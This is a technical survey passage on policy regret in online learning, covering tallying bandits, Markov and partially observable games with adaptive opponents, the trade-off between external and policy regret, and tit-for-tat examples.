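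Malik, Li and Singh (2022), in *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, restore the square-root rate for tallying bandits with finitely many actions and bandit feedback. In a tallying bandit, an action's expected loss depends only on how many times the learner has played it in the current round and the $m$ rounds before. A video service faces a similar problem if viewers' enjoyment of a genre depends on how often the service has recently recommended it. Malik and colleagues count the current round as part of the memory, so their $m$ corresponds to $m+1$ here.

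Complete policy regret compares the learner with the best sequence of actions of any kind. Repeating one action can be a poor standard when losses depend on past actions. Suppose there are two actions, and each gives a loss of 1 if the learner also played it in the previous round and 0 otherwise. Over $T$ rounds, repeating either action gives a total loss of $T-1$, while alternating gives 0.

Tallying bandits are easier to learn for two reasons. First, the rule that sets the losses never changes, so what the learner finds out in one round remains true later. The random-walk argument fails here because it relies on losses that keep changing. Second, the rule has few unknowns. With two actions and memory 9, there are 20 possible combinations of action and count, compared with 1,024 possible histories.

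It is not enough for the adversary to follow a fixed rule. Malik and colleagues describe an adversary that assigns a loss of 1 in every round unless the learner has just completed a secret sequence of $m$ actions and then plays a certain action. With two actions, finding the sequence takes on the order of $2^m$ rounds, or about a million when $m$ is 20. An adversary can't use such a sequence if its losses depend on earlier actions only through how many times each was played, because their order then has no effect.

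If the learner sees the losses without noise, it can try every combination of action and count, then plan the best sequence for the rest of the game. Its complete policy regret is at most $(m+2)K$, however long the game lasts. After the first round, the copying predictor is a tallying bandit with memory 1. One-boxing pays 0 if the learner has done it once in the last two rounds, including the current one, and 10 if it has done it twice. Two-boxing pays 11 if the learner has done it once and 1 if it has done it twice. A learner that knows only that counts matter can find these four payoffs within a few rounds, and its regret stays at about 6 in losses, or 66 in payoffs.

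With noisy losses, testing every combination of action and count before committing gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Malik and colleagues' algorithm reduces this to $(m+1)K\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. It starts with every plan that repeats after $\sqrt{T}$ rounds, since one of these is always nearly optimal, and gradually eliminates those that look clearly worse. To estimate the loss for a given action and count, it follows the surviving plan that produces that combination most often, so even its experiments use plans that still look good. It ignores the first half of each run, during which the effects of earlier play wear off.

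No algorithm can improve on order $\sqrt{(m+1)KT}$, so the algorithm's dependence on $T$ is optimal apart from logarithmic factors. But the algorithm is not practical. With two actions and a million rounds, it starts with $2^{1000}$ plans, and its bound has a constant of 1,200, so the guarantee is trivial until the game has lasted billions of rounds. Malik and colleagues leave a computationally efficient version as an open problem. *Weighted Tallying Bandits* (2023) studies a more general model, which they had proposed, in which recent plays can count for more than older ones.

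A fixed rule also helps when actions are vectors and expected rewards are linear in an unknown parameter. *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory* (2026) obtains regret that grows as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, with a main term of order $\sqrt{mdT}$ for vectors of dimension $d$. For a related problem, *Bellman-Centric Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound in which memory adds a term proportional to $m+1$ that does not grow with $T$.

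## Can a learner compete with policies richer than one repeated action?

A learner can have no policy regret relative to any repeated action and still miss a better way of playing. Suppose a predictor with memory 3 fills the opaque box when at least two of the learner's last three actions were one-boxing. The payoffs are the same as before, and the predictor counts the rounds before the game as one-boxing, so the box starts full.

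Always one-boxing earns 10 per round. Repeating the cycle one-box, one-box, two-box keeps the box full, because any three consecutive actions include two one-box actions. The cycle earns 10, 10 and 11, an average of 10⅓ per round. The table gives payoffs over 300 rounds.

| Play | Total payoff | Policy regret, best repeated action | Policy regret, best sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 3,100 | −100 | 1 |
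| Always one-boxes | 3,000 | 0 | 101 |
| Always two-boxes | 320 | 2,680 | 2,781 |

The best sequence earns 3,101. It two-boxes in the first round of each cycle and again in the last round, when doing so can't empty a later box. In the long run, no sequence averages more than 10⅓, because the box stays full only if the learner two-boxes at most once in every three rounds. Two-boxing more often in those rounds would gain at most 2 and empty at least one box, which loses 10.

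A mini-batched learner with blocks of 47 rounds can't play this cycle, because it holds each action for a whole block. At best it learns to one-box throughout.

One remedy is complete policy regret, which compares the learner with every possible sequence of actions. But Malik and colleagues show that no learner can meet this standard, even against an oblivious adversary. In each round, a coin toss decides which of two actions has a loss of 0 and which a loss of 1. Some sequence of actions loses nothing, while every learner loses $T/2$ on average over $T$ rounds, even with full information. A learner can therefore compete with richer comparators only if they exclude such lucky sequences or if the adversary follows a more predictable rule.

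The two-of-three predictor follows such a rule. After the first three rounds it is a tallying bandit, because the payoff depends only on the current action and the number of times the learner has played it in the last four rounds. A learner that knows this can two-box four times and then one-box four times. This tries all eight combinations of action and count, so the learner can then plan the best sequence. The learner earns 44 in those eight rounds, while the best sequence would earn about 83. Its complete policy regret therefore stays at about 40 in payoffs, or 4 in losses, however long the game lasts. Always one-boxing falls behind the best sequence by about 10,000 in payoffs over 30,000 rounds.

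### Comparators that switch or substitute actions

Arora and colleagues extended mini-batching to comparators that change action at most $s$ times during the game. The base learner must now have low external regret relative to such sequences. If $R(J)$ bounds that regret over $J$ rounds, the policy regret is at most

$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + (s+1)\tau.$$

The only new term is $s\tau$, which arises because a comparator may switch in the middle of a block, where the learner can't. This affects at most $s$ blocks and adds at most $\tau$ to the regret for each.

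EXP3.S, a variant of EXP3, provides the required base learner. The leading term of the policy regret is then $(m+1)(7Ks\ln(KT))^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$. With two actions, memory 1 and a million rounds, this term is 11.8 per cent of the number of rounds for policies with one switch and 25.3 per cent for policies with ten, compared with 4.3 per cent for a single repeated action.

The advertiser in Okumura's example would have needed only one switch, from low bids to high ones, but the theorem doesn't cover that case because the platform never forgets the test. The theorem doesn't help with the two-of-three predictor either, because the cycle switches twice in every three rounds, so both $s$ and the bound grow in proportion to $T$.

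The learner can still compete with the cycle by treating each pattern of three actions as one action. There are eight such patterns, and every three rounds become one longer round. The predictor has memory 1 in these longer rounds, so mini-batching gives sublinear policy regret relative to the best repeated pattern. But learning is slow. The cycle's advantage over constant one-boxing is only 1/33 per round in losses, and the leading term of the EXP3 bound falls below that after about 100 million rounds. Each action added to the pattern also doubles the number of patterns.

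Another kind of comparator modifies the learner's own play. Let $\phi$ be a rule that replaces each action with some action, possibly the same one, and let $\Phi$ be a set of such rules. Arora and colleagues define policy regret relative to these rules as

$$\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(f_t(X_1,\ldots,X_t)-f_t(\phi(X_1),\ldots,\phi(X_t))\Big)\right].$$

If $\Phi$ contains only rules that each turn every action into one fixed action $y$, this is the usual policy regret. In the policy version of internal regret, each rule replaces one particular action with another wherever it occurs. In the policy version of swap regret, $\Phi$ contains every possible rule. Ordinary internal and swap regret use $f_t(X_1,\ldots,X_{t-1},\phi(X_t))$ instead, so they change only the current action.

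A learner that repeats two-box, two-box, one-box against the two-of-three predictor always finds the box empty after the first two rounds, and averages ⅔ per round. Exchanging the two actions throughout would produce the profitable cycle of one-box, one-box, two-box, so the learner's policy swap regret is about 9⅔ per round. Its policy regret relative to repeated actions is about 9⅓ per round. Its ordinary swap regret is calculated with the box still empty, and is only about ⅓ per round, the gain from two-boxing every time.

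A learner that always one-boxes has a policy swap regret of 0. A rule $\phi$ replaces a given action the same way every time, so it can turn constant one-boxing only into constant one-boxing or constant two-boxing. Swap regret is therefore a demanding standard for learners whose play varies, but for a learner that repeats one action it is no stricter than a comparison with constant actions.

Arora and colleagues find that mini-batching works for these measures too. If the base learner's ordinary regret relative to the rules in $\Phi$ is at most $R(J)$, the policy version of that regret has the same bound as for repeated actions. An existing technique can supply a base learner with low internal regret by converting one with low external regret.

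### Why not treat each history as a state?

A more flexible comparator chooses its action based on recent events. For example, two-boxing exactly when the last two actions were both one-boxing produces the repeating cycle of one-box, one-box, two-box. Reinforcement learning, the study of how to act in an environment whose state depends on earlier actions, has methods for learning such rules. These methods can be applied here by treating each possible history of $m$ actions as a separate state.

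With $K$ actions there are $K^m$ such histories. The two-of-three predictor has 8 states, and a policy picks one of two actions in each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ policies. With two actions and memory 20, there are over a million states. Reinforcement learning methods usually need experience of each state, so Malik and colleagues expect regret of at least order $K^m$ from this approach. Arora and colleagues raise the same objection and add that reinforcement learning often assumes fixed probabilities for moving between states, whereas their adversary can choose a new loss function every round.

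The adversary that rewards only a secret sequence of actions shows that this exponential growth is unavoidable without further assumptions, such as the one that defines tallying bandits. For repeated games, Liu and colleagues define Repeated Policy Regret, which compares the learner with strategies rather than repeated actions.

### Policies in Markov games

In a Markov game, the players' actions change a state that affects later rewards. The game is played in episodes of $H$ steps, and $T$ now counts episodes. At each step, the learner sees which of $S$ states the game is in and chooses one of $A$ actions, while the opponent chooses one of $B$. The state and the two actions determine the learner's reward, which is between 0 and 1, and the probability of each possible next state. A deterministic policy specifies an action for every state and step.

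Policy regret now compares the learner with the best single policy repeated in every episode, and this policy can vary its actions within an episode. For example, if an episode consists of three Newcomb rounds, the cycle is a single policy.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, gave the first analysis of policy regret in these games. Their opponent responds to the learner's policies rather than its individual actions. In episode $t$, it plays the policy $f_t(\pi^1,\ldots,\pi^t)$, where $\pi^t$ is the learner's current policy. Like Newcomb's predictor, it can respond to a policy before the learner acts on it. If $V(\pi,\mu)$ is the learner's expected reward in an episode when it plays $\pi$ and the opponent plays $\mu$, the policy regret is

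$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(V\big(\pi,f_t(\pi,\ldots,\pi)\big)-V\big(\pi^t,f_t(\pi^1,\ldots,\pi^t)\big)\Big).$$

An opponent with memory $m$ responds to the current policy and the $m$ policies before it. Nguyen-Tang and Arora also count the current policy, so their $m$ is one higher.

With unlimited memory, an opponent can punish the learner's first policy forever, and regret is again linear. In Markov games, however, even an opponent that ignores the learner can be hard to learn against. If it switches among $L$ policies in an order the learner can't predict, the learner is in effect playing a game whose rules change secretly before each episode, and it must find a policy that does well on average. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that the regret can be of order $\sqrt{T(SA/L)^L}$ in a game with $SA+S$ states. With $S=L=20$ and two actions, this is about $1{,}000\sqrt{T}$, ignoring constants,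 so regret per episode can stay high for about a million episodes.

Requiring the opponent to follow a fixed rule excludes such switching, but the rule can still be arbitrary. In the next example, the learner's actions don't directly affect the states or the rewards. The opponent makes a rewarding move in the last step if the learner's policy is a secret policy $\pi^*$, and an unrewarding move otherwise. The opponent has memory 0 because it responds only to the current policy. Every other policy earns nothing and gives no clue to $\pi^*$, so the learner has to try them one by one. With $A$ actions, $S$ states and $H$ steps, there are $A^{HS}$ deterministic policies, which is about a million for two actions, five states and four steps.

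Seeing the opponent's whole policy after each episode wouldn't help the learner achieve low policy regret. Earlier researchers used this kind of feedback to make low external regret possible, because the external comparator faces the policy that the opponent reveals. The comparator in policy regret faces the opponent's response to a different policy, and the learner still hasn't seen that response.

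### Opponents that respond consistently

Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent is consistent. If two sequences of learner policies prescribe the same behaviour in a given state at a given step, the opponent must respond in the same way there, whatever the policies do elsewhere. This excludes the opponent with the secret policy and greatly reduces what the learner has to learn. Against a consistent opponent with memory 0, the learner needs to learn at most one response for each step, state and action of its own, or 40 responses in the example with a million policies.

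The condition also excludes some simple predictors. Suppose an episode consists of three Newcomb rounds, and the state records only the round number. The cycle and constant two-boxing both two-box in the third round. But the two-of-three predictor fills the box in that round when the learner repeats the cycle and leaves it empty when the learner always two-boxes. The predictor is therefore not consistent, although a learner could still succeed by testing all eight policies.

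Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that a self-interested opponent would naturally be consistent, but an opponent that plans ahead may not be. Suppose the opponent's first move takes the game to one of two states. It will choose the state where the learner's policy plays badly. So two policies that agree at the first step can still lead the opponent to make different first moves.

Consistency is not necessary for learning. If the opponent always gives the worst possible response to the current policy, the best comparator is a Nash equilibrium policy of the zero-sum game. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by changing policy alone. Nguyen-Tang and Arora note that an existing algorithm achieves policy regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ in this case, even though such an opponent may plan ahead. They leave open which conditions on the opponent are necessary.

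Their first algorithm is for consistent opponents with memory 0. It keeps every model of the opponent's responses that fits the data well, and adds a bonus to the estimated value of situations it has rarely seen. It then plays the policy that looks best under the most favourable of these models. Up to logarithmic factors, its policy regret is at most of order

$$H^3S^2AB+\sqrt{H^5SA^2BT}.$$

When the opponent has a longer memory, every change of policy disturbs the next $m$ episodes, so the second algorithm changes policy much less often. It chooses policies that explore the game, plays each one for $m$ episodes without collecting data, then keeps playing it to observe the opponent's settled response. After each stage, it discards policies that look clearly worse than the best. The learner must know an upper bound on $m$.

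This algorithm also has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, which is lower than the $T^{2/3}$ rate for general adversaries with bounded memory. As with tallying bandits, the improvement is possible because the opponent's rule never changes. But the bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{d^*}$, where $d^*$ is the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches a particular state and action at a given step. If $d^*$ is one in 10,000, this factor is 100. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect that some dependence on $d^*$ is unavoidable but have not proved it. Both algorithms also have to search through an exponentially large set of policies, so they require a lot of computation even though they need relatively little data.

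A year later, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2025) extended the $\sqrt{T}$ rate to larger games in *Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation*. They replaced the limit on the number of states with a condition on the Eluder dimension, which measures how often a model that fits all past observations can still be badly wrong about a new case.

### When the state is hidden

In a partially observable Markov game, neither player sees the state. Each receives signals about it, and a policy chooses actions from the player's own past observations and actions. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) describes the opponent's response in episode $t$ by a fixed map

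$$g^t = R(\pi^{t-m},\ldots,\pi^t).$$

The paper's $m$ is again one higher because it counts the current policy. After $m+1$ episodes of the same policy $\pi$, the response settles at $R(\pi,\ldots,\pi)$. Assuming a fixed map excludes opponents that keep learning or change their rule during the game, and assuming bounded memory excludes opponents that punish a past policy forever.

The opponent's response must also vary smoothly with the learner's policies. At each step, the opponent can use what it has seen to predict the probabilities of the learner's next action. If two sequences of policies lead to predictions that differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the opponent's action probabilities may differ by at most $L\varepsilon$, for a fixed constant $L$. The definition calculates the predictions as if the opponent followed a fixed reference policy, since otherwise the condition on its behaviour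 would depend on that behaviour.

A predictor that fills the box with probability equal to the learner's probability of one-boxing satisfies this condition with $L=1$. A predictor that fills the box whenever that probability exceeds one half violates it if the learner can choose any probability, because a tiny change around one half determines whether the box is filled. The paper cites a counterexample by Sang and Nguyen-Tang showing that, without a smoothness condition, sublinear policy regret can be impossible even against an opponent that follows a fixed rule with bounded memory.

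The paper's examples of smooth opponents include those that make the best response to a smoothed estimate of the learner's policy. These opponents seem to satisfy the smoothness condition only if they consider just the current step, because the condition compares predictions for that step alone. An opponent that changes its first move because of what the learner will do at the second step can violate it.

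The analysis makes two further assumptions about what the learner can observe. First, if two models of the game differ in how the hidden state evolves, they must also differ detectably in the observations they predict over a short run. This rules out games whose signals reveal so little about the state that learning would take exponentially many episodes. Second, every possible course of an episode must have at least some minimum probability under every model, which excludes strictly deterministic games unless the learner's models add a little noise.

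In each epoch, the learner repeats the policy that looks best under the most favourable model that fits its data. It ends the epoch early if a statistical test shows that new observations contradict that model.

To show that the test is necessary, the paper uses a game in which one action earns 3/4 on average and all the others earn 1/2. The learner considers it possible that any untried action earns 7/8, so it prefers untried actions to the best one. Without the test, each epoch is twice as long as the one before, so a million episodes contain at most 20 epochs. With 21 actions, the learner can spend every epoch on a different poor action and lose 1/4 per episode, or 250,000 in all.

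With the test, the policy regret is at most

$$\tilde{O}\left(H\sqrt{\bar\beta_T\,d_E\,T}+(m+1)H\log T\right),$$

where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors, $d_E$ is the Eluder dimension and $\bar\beta_T$ reflects how closely a model must fit the data for the learner to keep it. The number of hidden states and possible observations can make $d_E$ very large. With five states, two actions and three observations per player, and runs of two observations, its main term is about 8,100 for each step of an episode.

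A lower bound of order $\sqrt{d_E T}$ shows that no algorithm can improve the dependence on $T$ or $d_E$, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof uses a game with no hidden information and an opponent that always makes the same move. The learner's first action leads to one of $d$ states, one of which gives a reward slightly more often than the others. The difference is of order $\sqrt{d/T}$, or about 0.003 with ten states and a million episodes, so finding the better state takes many episodes. The difficulty comes from ordinary statistical uncertainty. The best dependence on $H$ and $m$ remains unknown.

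### Memory that fades

In the same paper, an opponent with geometrically fading memory keeps a running summary of the learner's policies,

$$z_t = \gamma z_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\,\varphi(\pi^t),$$

where $\varphi(\pi)$ describes a policy in numbers and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Its response must be a smooth function of $z_t$. For example, $\varphi(\pi)$ could be the probability that $\pi$ one-boxes, and a predictor could fill the box with probability $z_t$. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and a learner that has always two-boxed switches to always one-boxing, the predictor fills the box about 90 per cent of the time after 22 episodes.

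Repeating one policy for $k$ episodes multiplies the influence of earlier policies by $\gamma^k$, so the learner can use the same algorithm with a longer warm-up. For fixed $\gamma$, the regret is still of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, but each change of policy adds regret proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$. In a game of a million episodes, the warm-up takes about 1,450 episodes with $\gamma = 0.99$, ten times as long as with $\gamma = 0.9$.

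The extension excludes opponents that forget more slowly than this, such as those using fictitious play, which weights all past rounds equally.

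## Can the same play have low external regret and low policy regret?

Low external regret does not guarantee low policy regret, as always two-boxing against the copying predictor shows. Low policy regret does not guarantee low external regret either, although policy regret looks like the stricter measure. In their 2018 paper on repeated games, Arora and colleagues prove that against some adversaries, any play that keeps one measure sublinear makes the other linear. They also argue that the conflict disappears when both players use suitable learning algorithms, but that result relies on a narrower definition of policy regret.

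### An adversary that forces a choice

The adversary in their proof has memory 2, or 3 in the paper's own count, which includes the current action. The learner has two actions, 0 and 1, and receives a utility instead of a loss, so higher is better. If $x_t$ is the action in round $t$, the utility is

$$u_t(x_{t-2},x_{t-1},x_t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_{t-2}=x_{t-1}=1 \text{ and } x_t=0\\ \tfrac12 & \text{if } x_{t-2}=x_{t-1}=x_t=1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

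After playing 1 twice in a row, the learner can keep playing 1 and earn 1/2 per round. It can also switch to 0 and earn 1 for one round, but then it must play 1 twice more before it can earn anything again.

A learner that always plays 1 earns 1/2 in every round from the third on. Always playing 0 earns nothing, so this learner has no policy regret. Its external regret is about $T/2$, because switching to 0 in any of those rounds would have earned 1.

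Low external regret limits what the learner can earn. Suppose it earns 1/2 in $A$ rounds and 1 in $B$ rounds, for a total of $A/2+B$. With the history held fixed, action 0 would have earned 1 in each of these $A+B$ rounds, so the external regret is $A/2$. If this is low, nearly all the learner's utility comes from the $B$ rounds. Each $B$ round requires two plays of 1 that earn nothing, so $B$ is at most $T/3$. Always playing 1 earns about $T/2$, so the learner's policy regret is at least about $T/6$.

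The same counting gives $A+3B\le T$, which leads to one inequality for every learner:

$$6R_{\text{pol}}+2R_{\text{ext}}\ge T-6.$$

$R_{\text{pol}}$ is the expected policy regret and $R_{\text{ext}}$ is the expected external regret. The table gives long-run averages per round for four ways of playing.

| Play | Utility | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
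| Repeats 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Repeats 1, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The paper's proof also includes a stronger claim, that a learner with low external regret earns almost nothing. The cycle 1, 1, 0 is a counterexample, since it has no external regret and earns $T/3$, but the theorem still holds because $T/3$ is well below $T/2$. The paper's main text also describes a symmetric version, in which leaving either action after playing it twice pays 1. That version does not produce the conflict, because the cycle 1, 1, 0, 0 has no external regret and earns $T/2$, as much as any constant action.

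The inequality applies to the algorithms described earlier. Over 10,000 rounds, EXP3's external regret is at most about 167, so its policy regret against this adversary is at least 1,600. Over a million rounds, mini-batched EXP3 has a policy regret of at most about 64,000, so its external regret is more than 300,000. No algorithm can keep both regrets low against this adversary, so a designer has to decide which one matters.

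### Opponents that react slowly

Arora and colleagues consider such an adversary unlikely in practice, because a real opponent usually pursues its own interests instead of trying to cause regret. They therefore study two players who each use a learning algorithm to earn as much as they can in a repeated game. The result requires the algorithms to be stable, meaning that a player's probabilities depend only slightly on the other player's last few actions.

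Let $p_t$ be a player's action probabilities in round $t$, and let $\tilde p_t$ be the probabilities it would have used if the other player's last $m$ actions had been different. The algorithm is stable on average, with bound $S(T)$, if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t-\tilde p_t\rVert\right]\le S(T)$$

whatever the replacement actions are. For Hedge and EXP3, $S(T)$ is of order $m\sqrt T$. These algorithms use a learning rate of order $1/\sqrt T$, so a single round changes their probabilities very little. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, changing the opponent's last action changes each of Hedge's probabilities by at most about 0.006.

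If both players use stable algorithms with low external regret, Arora and colleagues prove that each player's policy regret, as they define it, is at most

$$\lVert U\rVert\,S(T)+R(T).$$

In this bound, $R(T)$ is the player's external regret and $\lVert U\rVert$ is the spectral norm of its payoff matrix. The proof replaces the player's recent actions with the comparator's in two steps. Replacing only the current action gains at most $R(T)$ in total, by the definition of external regret. Replacing the $m$ actions before it also alters the opponent's probabilities, but a stable opponent reacts so little that this adds at most $\lVert U\rVert S(T)$.

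For two Hedge players with two actions each, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, the same reasoning gives a bound of about $118+59m$. Each player's bound depends on that player's external regret and the opponent's stability, so a player with low external regret has the guarantee against any stable opponent, even one that learns badly.

### What the window leaves out

The bound applies to a windowed version of policy regret, which replaces only the learner's current action and the $m$ before it:

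$$\max_y\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(u_t(X_1,\ldots,X_{t-m-1},y,\ldots,y)-u_t(X_1,\ldots,X_t)\Big)\right].$$

This matches ordinary policy regret against an adversary with memory $m$, but Hedge bases its choices on the losses in all past rounds. Playing differently for only the last 50 rounds may therefore have almost no effect on a Hedge opponent's choices, even when doing so from the start could change them completely.

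Suppose a shop repeatedly offers good or shoddy goods and a customer decides whether to buy. The shop's payoffs are:

| Shop offers | Customer buys | Customer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Good goods | 0.7 | 0 |
| Shoddy goods | 1 | 0.3 |

The customer earns 1 for buying good products or refusing shoddy ones, and 0 otherwise. It learns the quality of the products after each round, and it uses Hedge. It is therefore stable and self-interested, as the theorem requires.

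A shop that always offers shoddy goods for 10,000 rounds earns about 3,040, because the customer soon stops buying. The shop's external regret is 0, because shoddy goods pay 0.3 more than good ones whatever the customer does. Its windowed policy regret is also 0 for a window of 50 earlier rounds. Switching to good products in those rounds would have raised the customer's probability of buying by at most 0.3, which is worth about 0.2 to the shop, less than the 0.3 it would lose by switching.

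But if the shop had offered good goods from the start, the customer would have learned to buy, and the shop would have earned about 6,960. Its ordinary policy regret is therefore about 3,920.

Low external regret and low policy regret conflict again in this game. The shop incurs 0.3 of external regret in every round in which it offers good goods, so it can keep that regret low only by offering shoddy goods almost always. It then earns an average of about 0.3 per round, when it could have earned about 0.7. Arora and colleagues conclude that play without external regret also has no policy regret in such games, but this holds only for the windowed measure.

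### Policy equilibrium

Players with low external regret approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is defined on the assumption that the others don't react when one player switches to a fixed action. Arora and colleagues define a policy equilibrium for players with low policy regret, where the others may react.

They treat each player as choosing a response function instead of an action. If both players have memory 1, player 1's function $f$ turns player 2's previous action into player 1's next action, and player 2's function $g$ does the reverse. Let $\pi$ be a probability distribution over pairs $(f,g)$. Drawing a new pair in each round and applying it to the previous actions produces a sequence of action pairs. Let $\sigma$ be a set of long-run frequencies for these action pairs that is consistent with $\pi$. Then $\pi$ is a policy equilibrium if, for some such $\sigma$ and every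 fixed action $a$ of player 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(a',b')\sim\sigma}\big[u_1(a',b')\big]\ge\mathbb{E}_{(f,g)\sim\pi}\big[u_1(a,g(a))\big],$$

and the same holds for player 2. The left side is what player 1 earns now. The right side is what it would earn by always playing $a$ while player 2 responded to $a$. If the players have no memory, the functions are single actions and the definition reduces to coarse correlated equilibrium.

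Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the cooperator earns 0. When both players use tit-for-tat, permanent mutual cooperation is a policy equilibrium, because a player who always defected would be met with defection and earn 0.2 instead of 0.6. Permanent mutual cooperation is not a coarse correlated equilibrium, because defecting would earn 1 if the other player continued to cooperate.

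If both players have sublinear policy regret in the windowed sense, their play converges to the set of policy equilibria. Arora and colleagues also prove that every coarse correlated equilibrium gives the long-run frequencies of some policy equilibrium, but the converse is false. Mutual defection is therefore also among the policy equilibria. Low policy regret allows players to settle on cooperation but doesn't ensure it.

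In their proof that the coarse correlated equilibria are included, both players follow the desired pattern and compare it with the actual frequencies of play after every $\sqrt T$ rounds. If the two differ too much, a player waits another $\sqrt T$ rounds and then switches to EXP3 for the rest of the game. In a game of 10,000 rounds, a deviation can permanently change the opponent's behaviour, but only after at least 100 rounds. A shorter window doesn't include this reaction, so the algorithms count as stable.

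### Repeated Policy Regret

Liu and colleagues object that a stable opponent hardly responds to recent play, so assuming stability excludes many of the reactions that make repeated games interesting. Tit-for-tat, for example, is not stable, because changing the other player's last action reverses its next move. They also consider constant actions too weak as comparators, since a good strategy in a repeated game usually depends on what the other player has done.

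Their alternative, Repeated Policy Regret, compares strategies. A strategy gives a player's action probabilities after every possible history of all the players' actions, and it may change between rounds. Let $J_T(\pi,\rho)$ be the player's expected total loss when it uses the strategies $\pi=(\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_T)$ and the opponents use $\rho=(\rho_1,\ldots,\rho_T)$. The regret is

$$J_T(\pi,\rho)-\min_{\hat\pi\in\mathcal C}J_T(\hat\pi,\rho),$$

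where $\mathcal C$ is the set of permitted comparators. The comparator plays from the first round, and the opponents respond to the history it creates. There is no window, so a change in round 1 can affect the loss in every later round.

The opponents' strategies $\rho$ are still the same on both sides of the comparison. If an opponent revises its strategy after seeing how the player's strategy has changed, the comparator faces the revisions that the player's actual strategies produced. The measure therefore counts opponents' reactions to the player's actions, but not their reactions to changes in the player's strategy.

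The comparators and opponents must be limited in some ways. For instance, the comparator's strategy must not change too much over the game. Liu and colleagues show this with a game in which the player guesses which side of a coin the opponent will show. The opponent always shows the side the player is less likely to guess, so the player loses at least 1/2 per round on average, while a comparator that could change freely would guess correctly every time.

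The comparator must also have imperfect recall, meaning it can't respond in arbitrarily different ways to different histories. Otherwise, it could win the same guessing game with one fixed strategy that works out the round number from the length of the history and looks up the right guess. Opponents must also have imperfect recall, because an opponent that can retain information about the first move can punish that move forever. Liu and colleagues conclude that without these conditions, sublinear Repeated Policy Regret is impossible in general.

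Their positive results use a more precise condition, exponentially decaying memory. If two histories agree on the last $L$ rounds, the probability of any action after one must be at least $1-\gamma^{L+1}$ times its probability after the other, for a fixed $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma=1/2$, an action's probability can differ by at most about 7 per cent between two histories that share their last three rounds.

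This condition limits the influence of the distant past, whereas stability limits that of the recent past. Hedge is stable but doesn't satisfy the new condition, because it gives the earliest rounds as much weight as the latest. A noisy tit-for-tat opponent, which cooperates with probability 0.95 after cooperation and 0.05 after defection, satisfies the new condition but isn't stable. The consistency condition that Nguyen-Tang and Arora use for Markov games differs from both, because it restricts how an opponent responds to similar policies, not how quickly it forgets.

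### Three ways to minimise it

Minimising Repeated Policy Regret is hard because the expected loss multiplies together the probabilities a player chooses in successive rounds. This makes the loss non-convex, so gradient methods can stop at a poor solution. Liu and colleagues propose three approaches.

One approach assumes access to an oracle that can optimise non-convex functions. The regret is then sublinear if the comparator changes slowly and everyone has exponentially decaying memory. The necessary conditions are therefore nearly sufficient, but such an oracle may be computationally intractable.

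Another approach replaces the regret with a local version. It considers changing the strategy in one round only, returning to the original strategy afterwards, and adds up the gains from all such changes. The opponents still react to each change. The local regret is linear in the strategy for each round, so a player can reduce it by gradient descent. If the player uses a history of $m+1$ rounds, the bound on average local regret for two players with two actions each is of order

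$$4^{m+1}\sqrt{P_T/T}+\left(5\gamma\right)^{m+1},$$

apart from smaller factors, where $P_T$ limits the total change in the comparator's strategy. The proof requires $\gamma$ to be at most 1/8. To bring the second term below 0.01, the player needs a history of ten rounds, and the factor in the first term is then over a million.

The limit on $\gamma$ also excludes most strategic reactions. Under this limit, a two-action opponent's probability of cooperating can differ by at most 1/15 between any two histories, for example 0.533 after cooperation and 0.467 after defection. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting gains at least 0.2 immediately, and such a weak reaction reduces the payoff from later rounds by less than 0.1. Always defecting is therefore the best reply to every opponent this guarantee covers.

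The remaining approach minimises Repeated Policy Regret itself against opponents that change their strategies slowly. It turns the repeated game into a Markov game whose state is the history of the last $M$ rounds. The player optimises the long-run frequency of each combination of history and actions, because the average loss is linear in these frequencies. The frequencies also depend on the opponents' strategies, which the player doesn't know in advance, so the algorithm adds constraints that keep the strategies implied by the frequencies close to the opponents' actual behaviour.

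This guarantee requires all players and the comparator to have memory of at most $M$ rounds and to give every action some minimum probability after every history. It covers the noisy tit-for-tat opponent. Cooperating 95 per cent of the time with that opponent earns about 0.56 per round, while defecting 95 per cent of the time earns about 0.27, so a player with low Repeated Policy Regret must learn to cooperate most of the time. Learning may be slow, because halving the average regret can take sixteen times as many rounds if the total change in strategies stays within a fixed limit.

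Both the local method and the Markov-game method use the opponents' whole strategies, including what they would have done after histories that didn't occur. This is much more information than a player gets by observing actions.

### Tit-for-tat and the Stag Hunt

Liu and colleagues use tit-for-tat in the same prisoner's dilemma to illustrate the kind of play that does well under their measure. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round and earn 0.6 each. If both players instead have sublinear external regret, their average play converges to mutual defection, which earns each player 0.2 per round.

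Over 100 rounds, a tit-for-tat player earns 60. The external comparator defects in every round while the opponent continues to cooperate, and earns 100, so the external regret is 40. Repeated Policy Regret is only 0.4, because the best alternative is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, when the opponent can no longer respond. Defecting earlier also gains 0.4 immediately, but the opponent then defects in response.

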